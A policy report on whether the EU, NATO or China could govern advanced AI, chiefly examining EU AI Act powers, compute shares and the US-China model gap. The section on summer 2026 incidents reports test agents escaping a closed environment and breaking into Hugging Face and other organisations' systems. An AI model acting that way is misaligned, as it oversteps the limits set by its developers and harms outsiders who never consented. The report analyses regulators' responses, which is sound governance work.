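# Could the European Union, NATO or China govern the risks of advanced AI?

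## What would governing advanced AI require, and why look to the EU, NATO or China?

Governing advanced AI means trying to control how companies and states develop the most capable artificial intelligence, through laws, inspections, export controls and international agreements. No world body has authority over that development. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, do most of it, and much of what governments know about it comes from those companies. Researchers, diplomats and some developers have therefore asked which existing power could govern it. The European Union has a large market and a binding AI law. NATO ties the United States, home of the leading developers, to 31 allies. China has advanced developers and a government that can give them orders.

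Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is the hardest case for the EU, NATO or China. No developer has announced such a system. Some US government texts since September 2026, however, use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time, including those a company has trained but not yet released. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run their models. Governments care about it because they can count and withhold chips and data centres, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email.

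### The dangers at issue

Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or shut down a system that acted against their interests. It is the last in a long list of AI risks in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people with access to a capable model. Carnegie's list includes easier routes to biological and nuclear weapons and weaker cybersecurity. The cyber risk has since become pressing. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that models able to dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away.

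Competition for the lead in advanced AI could also cause a war. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence has a reason to race, to sabotage the rival or, at worst, to attack first. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, describes the prize as a strategic advantage that no rival could match, and notes that opponents of a slowdown often cite that prospect.

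The final danger is concentrated power. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence could escape the checks that courts, voters and other states now provide. Some of that concentration has already happened. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that a few firms, "controlled by a handful of men", hold the main chokepoints: compute, cloud services, model development and deployment.

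A remedy for one of these dangers can worsen another. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) lets anyone download and run it, which spreads power widely but also helps people who want to misuse it. Gathering all frontier work into one international project might reduce the pressure to race, but it would also concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled the project. Each actor therefore needs to be assessed against each danger separately, because it may be able to govern misuse well but not concentrated power.

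### Four tasks

Whatever the danger, an actor governing AI has to set limits, see what developers are doing, stop violations, and keep the support of other states.

A limit on AI could be a fixed threshold or a maximum rate of progress. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested a global agreement to cap the yearly growth of capability at the frontier. It gave no figure, and any figure would be hard to apply because there is no agreed unit of AI capability. Developers' resources are easier to measure but track capability only loosely. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A ceiling on size or compute would therefore have to come down over time to keep restricting the same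 abilities.

One way to see what developers are doing is to test their models. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. Before the planned publication date, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. The result was useful, but Moonshot had already released the model. Inspecting a training run, or a model that a company uses only internally, requires the company's consent or a law that compels access. Chatham House finds that regulators mostly depend on voluntary access and on what developers report about themselves.

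Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of stopping, or something close to it. On 16 June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, ranked Fable 5 first and noted that it was unavailable. A week later Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release it and a sister model, Mythos 5, because of concerns about safety and national security. A government can have that kind of control over a company on its own soil, but to influence a foreign company it has to use something the company needs. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on how data centres rent computing power to Chinese customers, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which also trades as Z.ai, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.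 Timing also matters, because no authority can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the testers had found Kimi K3 dangerous, anyone who wanted to act would have had only days.

The support of other states matters because companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. Britain sought broad support by inviting China to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a decision the Carnegie Endowment called prudent. At the summit, 28 nations agreed to commission a joint expert report on the science. Such broad participation is rare. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, cites the body's 2024 finding that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

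### Four tests

To do these jobs, an actor first needs capacity, which includes legal powers, expertise, money, and leverage over developers who would rather not comply. Chatham House compares the €1 billion that the EU allotted to implementing and enforcing its AI Act with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 alone. A regulator needs enough chips and engineers to test a model without relying on the developer's claims, though it does not need to match the companies' spending on data centres. Chatham House judges that most agencies lack both the chips and the engineers.

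An actor also needs an incentive to use the powers it has. In Chatham House's account, the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by international agreement when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights to outsiders. In the EU, industry pressure and fear of American retaliation have shifted attention from safety towards competitiveness. These are judgements about current politics, which can change quickly. Chesterman notes that by mid-2026 worries about cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, although companies take part voluntarily and the benchmarking is classified.

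AI policy can change quickly, which is a good reason to check stated intentions against track records. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips. The international AI summits changed focus just as quickly. Two years after Britain's summit on AI safety, the 2025 summit took "AI Action" as its theme, and many attendees described it as closer to a trade show.

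The remaining test is acceptance by other states, which would need to follow the actor's lead or at least not work against it. Widely accepted agreements often have less binding force. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The recommendation binds none of them, and the United States, which rejoined the agency in 2023, had still not adopted it when Carnegie wrote.

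### From one world agency to the powers that exist

Early proposals called for a new institution rather than relying on existing powers. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, while smaller projects would not need licences or audits. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed their systems, and regulate how they secured them. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find projects above the threshold. The three expected the agency to develop in stages, with companies voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme before individual countries implemented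 it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea.

The proposal came from people who ran OpenAI, one of the companies such an agency would inspect. In the same text, they argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, saying that a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might fail. The same objection applies, less strongly, to their agency, because inspectors would also have to monitor much of the world's computing to find every project above a threshold.

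Carnegie judged that within a year the search for a single institution had faded. Its researchers instead expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks and networks of cities. Carnegie gave three reasons for thinking this form suits AI. Governments need to make progress on several fronts at once, from basic science to military use. They can open one forum to everyone and limit another to a few like-minded states. They can also begin with declarations and shared norms, without waiting years for a treaty that may never be agreed.

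Carnegie's researchers acknowledged that without a central authority, gaps and duplication appear, and a state that dislikes one body can turn to another or found a rival. They cited cyberspace as a warning, because disputes among the major powers fragmented its governance. A patchwork may still work well enough for most uses of AI, since a gap in the rules on hiring software, for example, harms a limited number of people. But if one uncontrolled superintelligent system could do irreparable damage, a patchwork that covers nine out of ten developers does not solve the problem.

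Chesterman, an international lawyer at the National University of Singapore, raised a different objection in October 2026, in a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. He counted more than 400 uses of the word "we" in the book and asked who "we" are. He argued that explaining why the world needs rules does not explain why the people who hold power would create them, so institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power. States can still regulate markets, control strategic inputs such as chips, and impose costs on firms, but private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. He found the same imbalance in the wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. The states committed themselves to bring their digital legislation into line with international law, but asked technology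 companies only to respect human rights.

His history of institutions supports the same conclusion. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chatham House likewise expects durable AI governance to come, if at all, in response to a crisis. There are exceptions, such as the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which Chesterman cites as a case of swift action. But if new institutions usually arrive after a disaster, whoever governs AI before a disaster has to exist already. This is the best reason for asking about the EU, NATO and China, whatever their faults.

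Some doubt that governments can govern AI at all. In *How — and who — should govern AI?*, Alina Polyakova, who heads the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, uses the EU to argue that legislators cannot foresee what AI will be able to do, so their rules are out of date almost as soon as they are made. She expects more from the constraints that developers build into their models, and points to companies whose safety frameworks already exceed what the law requires. Laws do lag, but a company can drop a safeguard it adopted voluntarily, and Chatham House describes a market that rewards secrecy and speed. Built-in constraints may well handle most of the daily governance of AI, but that leaves open who would make a developer keep them when a competitor pulls ahead.

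### Where the developers and the computing power are

If power matters this much, so does its location. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

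Figures for the EU are harder to find. The bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the EU's share below 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, citing data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Epoch AI's May 2025 count gives the same US and Chinese shares in large computing clusters, with marginal roles for Germany and France. A rapid European recovery looks unlikely, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at around 5% in 2031.

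China's position is stronger than Europe's but more fragile than its share of AI compute suggests. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. It also estimates, with a wide range, that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Chinese developers are also short of money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Stanford HAI notes that almost every leading AI chip is made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, a chokepoint that lies outside all three candidates.

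The best models come from the countries with the most chips. In late November 2026 the best public model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and Tom's Hardware found models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Europe's best model, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, scored 26 in a snapshot of the index that the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka took on 2 November. In October Artificial Analysis had ranked it as the best model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open models scored higher, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

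Several groups have estimated the gap between American and Chinese models in months rather than index points. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Its data appear to run to the end of 2025. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months, with chips scarcer in China and American developers guarding their models more closely against copying.

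By one measure, Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence found them only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. When the best models all score above 80 on a test, a gap of a few points may hide a larger difference on harder work, so estimates of the gap in months deserve more weight. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

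All these comparisons use released models. Outsiders cannot say how far apart the unreleased ones are, and a developer close to superintelligence might not release its best system. Still, with a lag of four to nine months, a limit that held back only American developers for a year could end their lead. Limiting only Chinese or European developers would not affect the most advanced work.

### Three candidates of different kinds

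The EU's 27 member states have given common institutions the power to make law for all of them, and foreign companies must obey that law when they sell there. NATO is an alliance of 32 members that decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it makes no laws for companies. China is a single sovereign state, so its leaders can instruct Chinese companies without bargaining with other governments, and no other government has a vote on what they decide.

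It would be unfair to hold all three to one job description, because an actor can contribute in several roles:

- A regulator writes rules for developers and checks that they follow them, as the EU does under the AI Act.
- A builder develops frontier AI itself, or pays for it, to gain a say in how the work proceeds. OpenAI's founders raised this possibility in 2023 when they imagined major governments setting up a joint project that existing efforts would join.
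- An enforcer imposes costs on those who refuse to comply. American export controls on chips are the clearest working example.
- A convenor brings others to the table. Britain did so in 2023, and China has tried since July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai.
- A party to a treaty accepts limits on its own conduct in return for limits on others. States with frontier developers have the most to give up in such a bargain, which is why most treaty proposals turn on the United States and China.

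The EU, China and NATO each have a different kind of influence over AI developers. The EU can bar the leading American companies from its market but cannot direct their research. China can direct its own companies, which are some months behind the American ones. NATO's members include the United States, the only government with legal authority over the leading companies, but NATO cannot make it use that authority.

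## What can the EU make AI developers do?

The EU's power over AI developers comes mainly from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter itself through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes, impose fines and take a model off the European market. By early December 2026, it had publicly used only its power to demand documents.

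### Which models the strictest rules cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because the AI Act treats those models as a possible source of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the main examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list covers misuse and loss of control, but not a race between states or the concentration of power in a few companies.

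The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would need about 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 chips would need about a month. A company whose model is above the threshold may try to convince the Commission that the model poses no such risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of business users. It can adjust the threshold without a new law, and will probably need to as training becomes more efficient.

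A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the duty as starting when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office should therefore learn of a new frontier model before the public does, at least if the company plans to sell it in the EU.

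### What their developers must do

European Commission guidance lists the main duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by having testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. All these duties still apply if a developer publishes a model's weights.

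The Act sets no ceiling on capability and names no level of risk at which development must stop. Unlike a drug maker, which needs a regulator's approval before it sells a medicine, an AI company can release a model without approval. The company judges the risks itself, and the AI Office can then question that judgement. Of the four tasks of governance, the Act therefore helps more with seeing what developers are doing than with setting limits on it.

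The legal text also lacks detail, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to supply it. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way. Under the safety chapter, signatories write down in advance which levels of risk they would accept, how they would recognise that a model was approaching those levels, and what they would then do. They also send the AI Office a report on each new model.

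*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail.

Whether a company has signed the Code can matter a good deal. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. But the Act requires testing by state-of-the-art methods, and its preamble allows internal or external testers. The Code has the firmer requirement for outside testers,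 so Meta would have more room than OpenAI to argue that its own staff are enough.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. A model that escaped from a test and did little damage might not qualify, although a regulator could learn a lot from it about the risk of losing control. The Code partly fixes this by naming serious cybersecurity breaches and giving signatories five days to make a first report.

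For the first year these duties carried no penalties, and compliance was uneven. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that, as of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none of the training data summaries that the Act had required since August 2025. The researchers graded five summaries from other developers, and four passed, including those from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Swiss project Apertus. Small teams could write an adequate summary, so the large companies had the means to do the same. The requirement is one of the least demanding in the Act, so their failure to meet it is a poor sign for their compliance with the harder ones.

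### From questions to a ban

The AI Office starts with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it questions a developer about its practices and presses for improvements. The European Commission describes these talks as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for when they are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the formal powers as a sequence of increasingly severe steps.

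Under Article 91 the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. Such requests often come before a formal investigation, but receiving one does not mean that a developer is accused of wrongdoing.

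Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents leave questions open, or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Office may appoint outside specialists and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses now risks a fine, but until August 2026 the Office had to rely on voluntary cooperation. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, had produced no agreement on access.

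If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission order the company to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may negotiate first, and if the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Christoph thinks these commitments could become a powerful tool because they could change a company's conduct without years of litigation, but he warns that accepting vague assurances would teach developers that the Office wants to avoid a fight.

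Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some press reports give 7%, but that is the maximum for practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, or €35 million if that is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 101 applies the same 3% ceiling to refusing information or access as to other breaches. Mondaq's briefing also reads it this way, though Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for those refusals. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A young company that spends heavily and sells little would face a much smaller maximum, however dangerous its model.

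The AI Office has gained another way to investigate AI developers since Christoph wrote. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. It also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. For these systems, officials can interview people and inspect the company's premises, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent right to enter a building where a company is training a model, and EU officials could not use such a right in California without American consent.

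Even a recall would have limited effect on the risks from a very dangerous model. The company would have to stop selling the model in the EU, but it could go on training and using it elsewhere, and any downloaded weights would stay in circulation. The threat of a recall influences developers because they would lose revenue. It may also influence what they do outside the EU through the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than two.

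### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained the power to do so. The Mondaq briefing dates them to 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn message that Virkkunen posted that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

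More than 30 companies in total received questions about safety or copyright, according to remarks by the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Virkkunen later gave a breakdown that fits this total, in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq instead reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone.

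In the safety requests, the Commission asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after release. It included guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission has therefore put the same kind of binding questions to developers in both leading AI countries, which no American or Chinese regulator is known to have done.

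### The summer incidents

Break-ins by AI models under test prompted the questions about security. In mid-July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, left a closed test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The agent ran on two OpenAI models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment for those tests and left it connected to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

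In these incidents, models well short of superintelligence acted outside the limits their developers had set and against outsiders who had not consented. The incidents happened inside companies that had signed the Code's safety chapter. They are therefore a fair test of what the EU can find out and what it can do about it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the EU can find out about incidents. Officials said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters). The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November Virkkunen was saying that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall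 view, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

She also said the gaps exist because companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Fines cannot fix this, because a developer with a duty to report incidents can report only those its own monitoring has detected. Better monitoring would have to come from the duty to reduce risks, which the AI Office could enforce by ordering a company to improve its safeguards.

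The Commission received replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December 2026, it had announced no formal proceedings under these rules and had fined nobody.

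Four months from new powers to a likely investigation is a reasonable pace by the standards of EU regulation. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The platforms' duties under that law began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. But none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, and X was first fined under the law in December 2025. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its AI powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If so, a prompt investigation would matter even if the penalty came much later. But if a case about one generation of models took as long as X's, developers would be selling the next generation, or the one after that, by the time it ended.

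### Does the Act cover a model that is not on the market?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong argument that the Act does not apply to testing at all. Constantin reports that lawyers read its research exemption as excluding tests from the Act's rules. The exemption covers research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company is using for research, development or prototyping before their release. A regulator cannot easily enforce duties for general-purpose AI models against a model that the law does not yet count as one.

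The Commission disagrees, and Virkkunen has replied that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. The text supports this reading. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. The duty to notify can also start before a model is finished. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to argue that the break-ins were a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

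The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Commission would be unwise to rest its case on the argument that a model attacking real companies is being tested in such conditions. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and neither developer planned for its models to break into anything.

Much will depend on which models were involved. The exemption offers little protection for a model already sold in the EU, because it ends when the model reaches the market. If the company released the model after the test, the Commission can argue that poor containment shows the company badly assessed a product it was about to sell. Both arguments seem strong enough to justify opening a case, but neither applies to a model that a company doesn't plan to sell in the EU.

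A developer would probably use a superintelligent system inside the company first, before releasing it or without ever doing so. In this kind of internal deployment, a company might use its best model to write code, run experiments and help design a successor. The Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company might struggle to meet the first condition if its internal model helped to build its next commercial one. It could meet the condition more easily if it kept the whole line of research in-house or sold its products only outside the EU.

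In October Virkkunen told dpa that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That advice is reasonable for products, but a developer could follow it and still use its most dangerous model internally, where the Act is weakest. The Commission would still have some influence, because the company would presumably want to keep selling its other models in Europe. Officials could ask about the unreleased model, but they might not have a legal right to an answer.

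A company that received a fine or an order could challenge it in the EU's courts, which would then have to decide whether the AI Act covers internal deployment. Lawmakers could settle the question sooner by amending the Act to mention internal deployment explicitly. Until the courts or lawmakers settle it, the AI Office has to act on an interpretation of its powers that no court has tested.

### Military and national security uses

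The AI Act clearly excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The developer of a general-purpose model sold commercially must still meet the Act's civilian obligations if an army also uses the model, but a version made only for that army falls outside the Act.

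This matters because governments are likely to want superintelligence for their armed forces and intelligence services. If a member state built such a system purely for defence, the AI Office could not ask to see it. Nor could it ask to see secret work that an American company did for the Pentagon. The Act therefore offers little protection against a military race, and its protection against concentrated power does not cover the power of governments.

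### Staff and expertise

The AI Office also needs people who can tell whether a developer's answers are true. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen had earlier said that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Financial Express, citing the Associated Press, reported just before enforcement began that the EU had added 38 people. If those were new posts, the team had roughly doubled, but the number is so close to the other two that it may describe the same people. The safety questions alone go to about ten companies, so a team of about 40 would have four people for each, and the same staff would also have to do any model testing.

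Christoph also thinks the Office is seriously short of staff and doubts that there are many independent evaluators for it to hire. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the present team, and 2030 is late if capabilities keep advancing at the current pace. The terms of employment make recruitment harder. When the Office first advertised for technology specialists, in 2024, it offered EU citizens temporary contracts on civil-service pay, while AI companies were paying people with the same skills several times as much.

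Outside experts fill part of the gap. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. No more than three can be nationals of the same country. On 9 October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents of loss of control. Its members can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. This is a useful check on officials who might prefer to avoid a dispute with a large company. But the panel only advises, and it cannot replace engineers who spend months working with a model. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers too, through which it could learn more about an undisclosed model from one employee than from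 a round of formal questions.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a government can do with more technical staff and less legal power. The British government put £100 million into the institute's forerunner in 2023, and the institute has since tested many frontier models before or soon after release. It has no legal power to demand access, so developers could stop cooperating at any time. Even so, it had already tested Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, when the Commission was still in talks with the company, and The Decoder knew of no other public authority that had. Developers seem to have given the institute access partly because its staff could find problems they wanted to know about, which suggests that technical expertise can help a government get access to models as well as test them.

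The Commission is now trying to build some of that expertise itself. In September it said it was setting up secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. It has not yet announced an evaluation under Article 92.

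## Do EU rules change what American and Chinese developers do?

EU rules influence foreign companies mainly through the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2012 term for companies' adoption of EU standards worldwide. Foreign governments also sometimes copy EU laws. Data protection is the best-known case. After the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide, and Brazil passed a similar law. Companies tend to follow EU rules everywhere when the EU market is too large to give up, the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, regulators enforce them, and separate regional versions of the product would be expensive.

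The EU market, with about 450 million people, is large enough to matter to AI developers. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training runs and data centres, because American sales alone might not cover the cost. EU rules are also stricter than those in the United States, where developers submit models for testing voluntarily. But the AI Act sets no ceiling on capability, so companies that applied it worldwide would test their models more carefully without having to make them less capable.

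Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the Act to considerably influence global markets, but did not think Europe's efforts alone would produce a comprehensive international standard. That looks right so far. Most leading American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted the Act as a model.

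### Splitting the product by region

A company trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells the same model in many countries, because making separate versions for different markets would be expensive. If the company protects the weights against theft to satisfy the AI Office, everyone benefits, and it needs to test the model for dangerous biological knowledge only once. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for duties that concern the model itself.

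Companies can much more easily vary access to the model by country, since they can switch a service off in some places. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26%. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets to regulation.

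Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of the delays, especially the rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Britain has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI says this is because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slow to explain how it applied to language models. Some of the delay therefore came from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce without weakening the rules.

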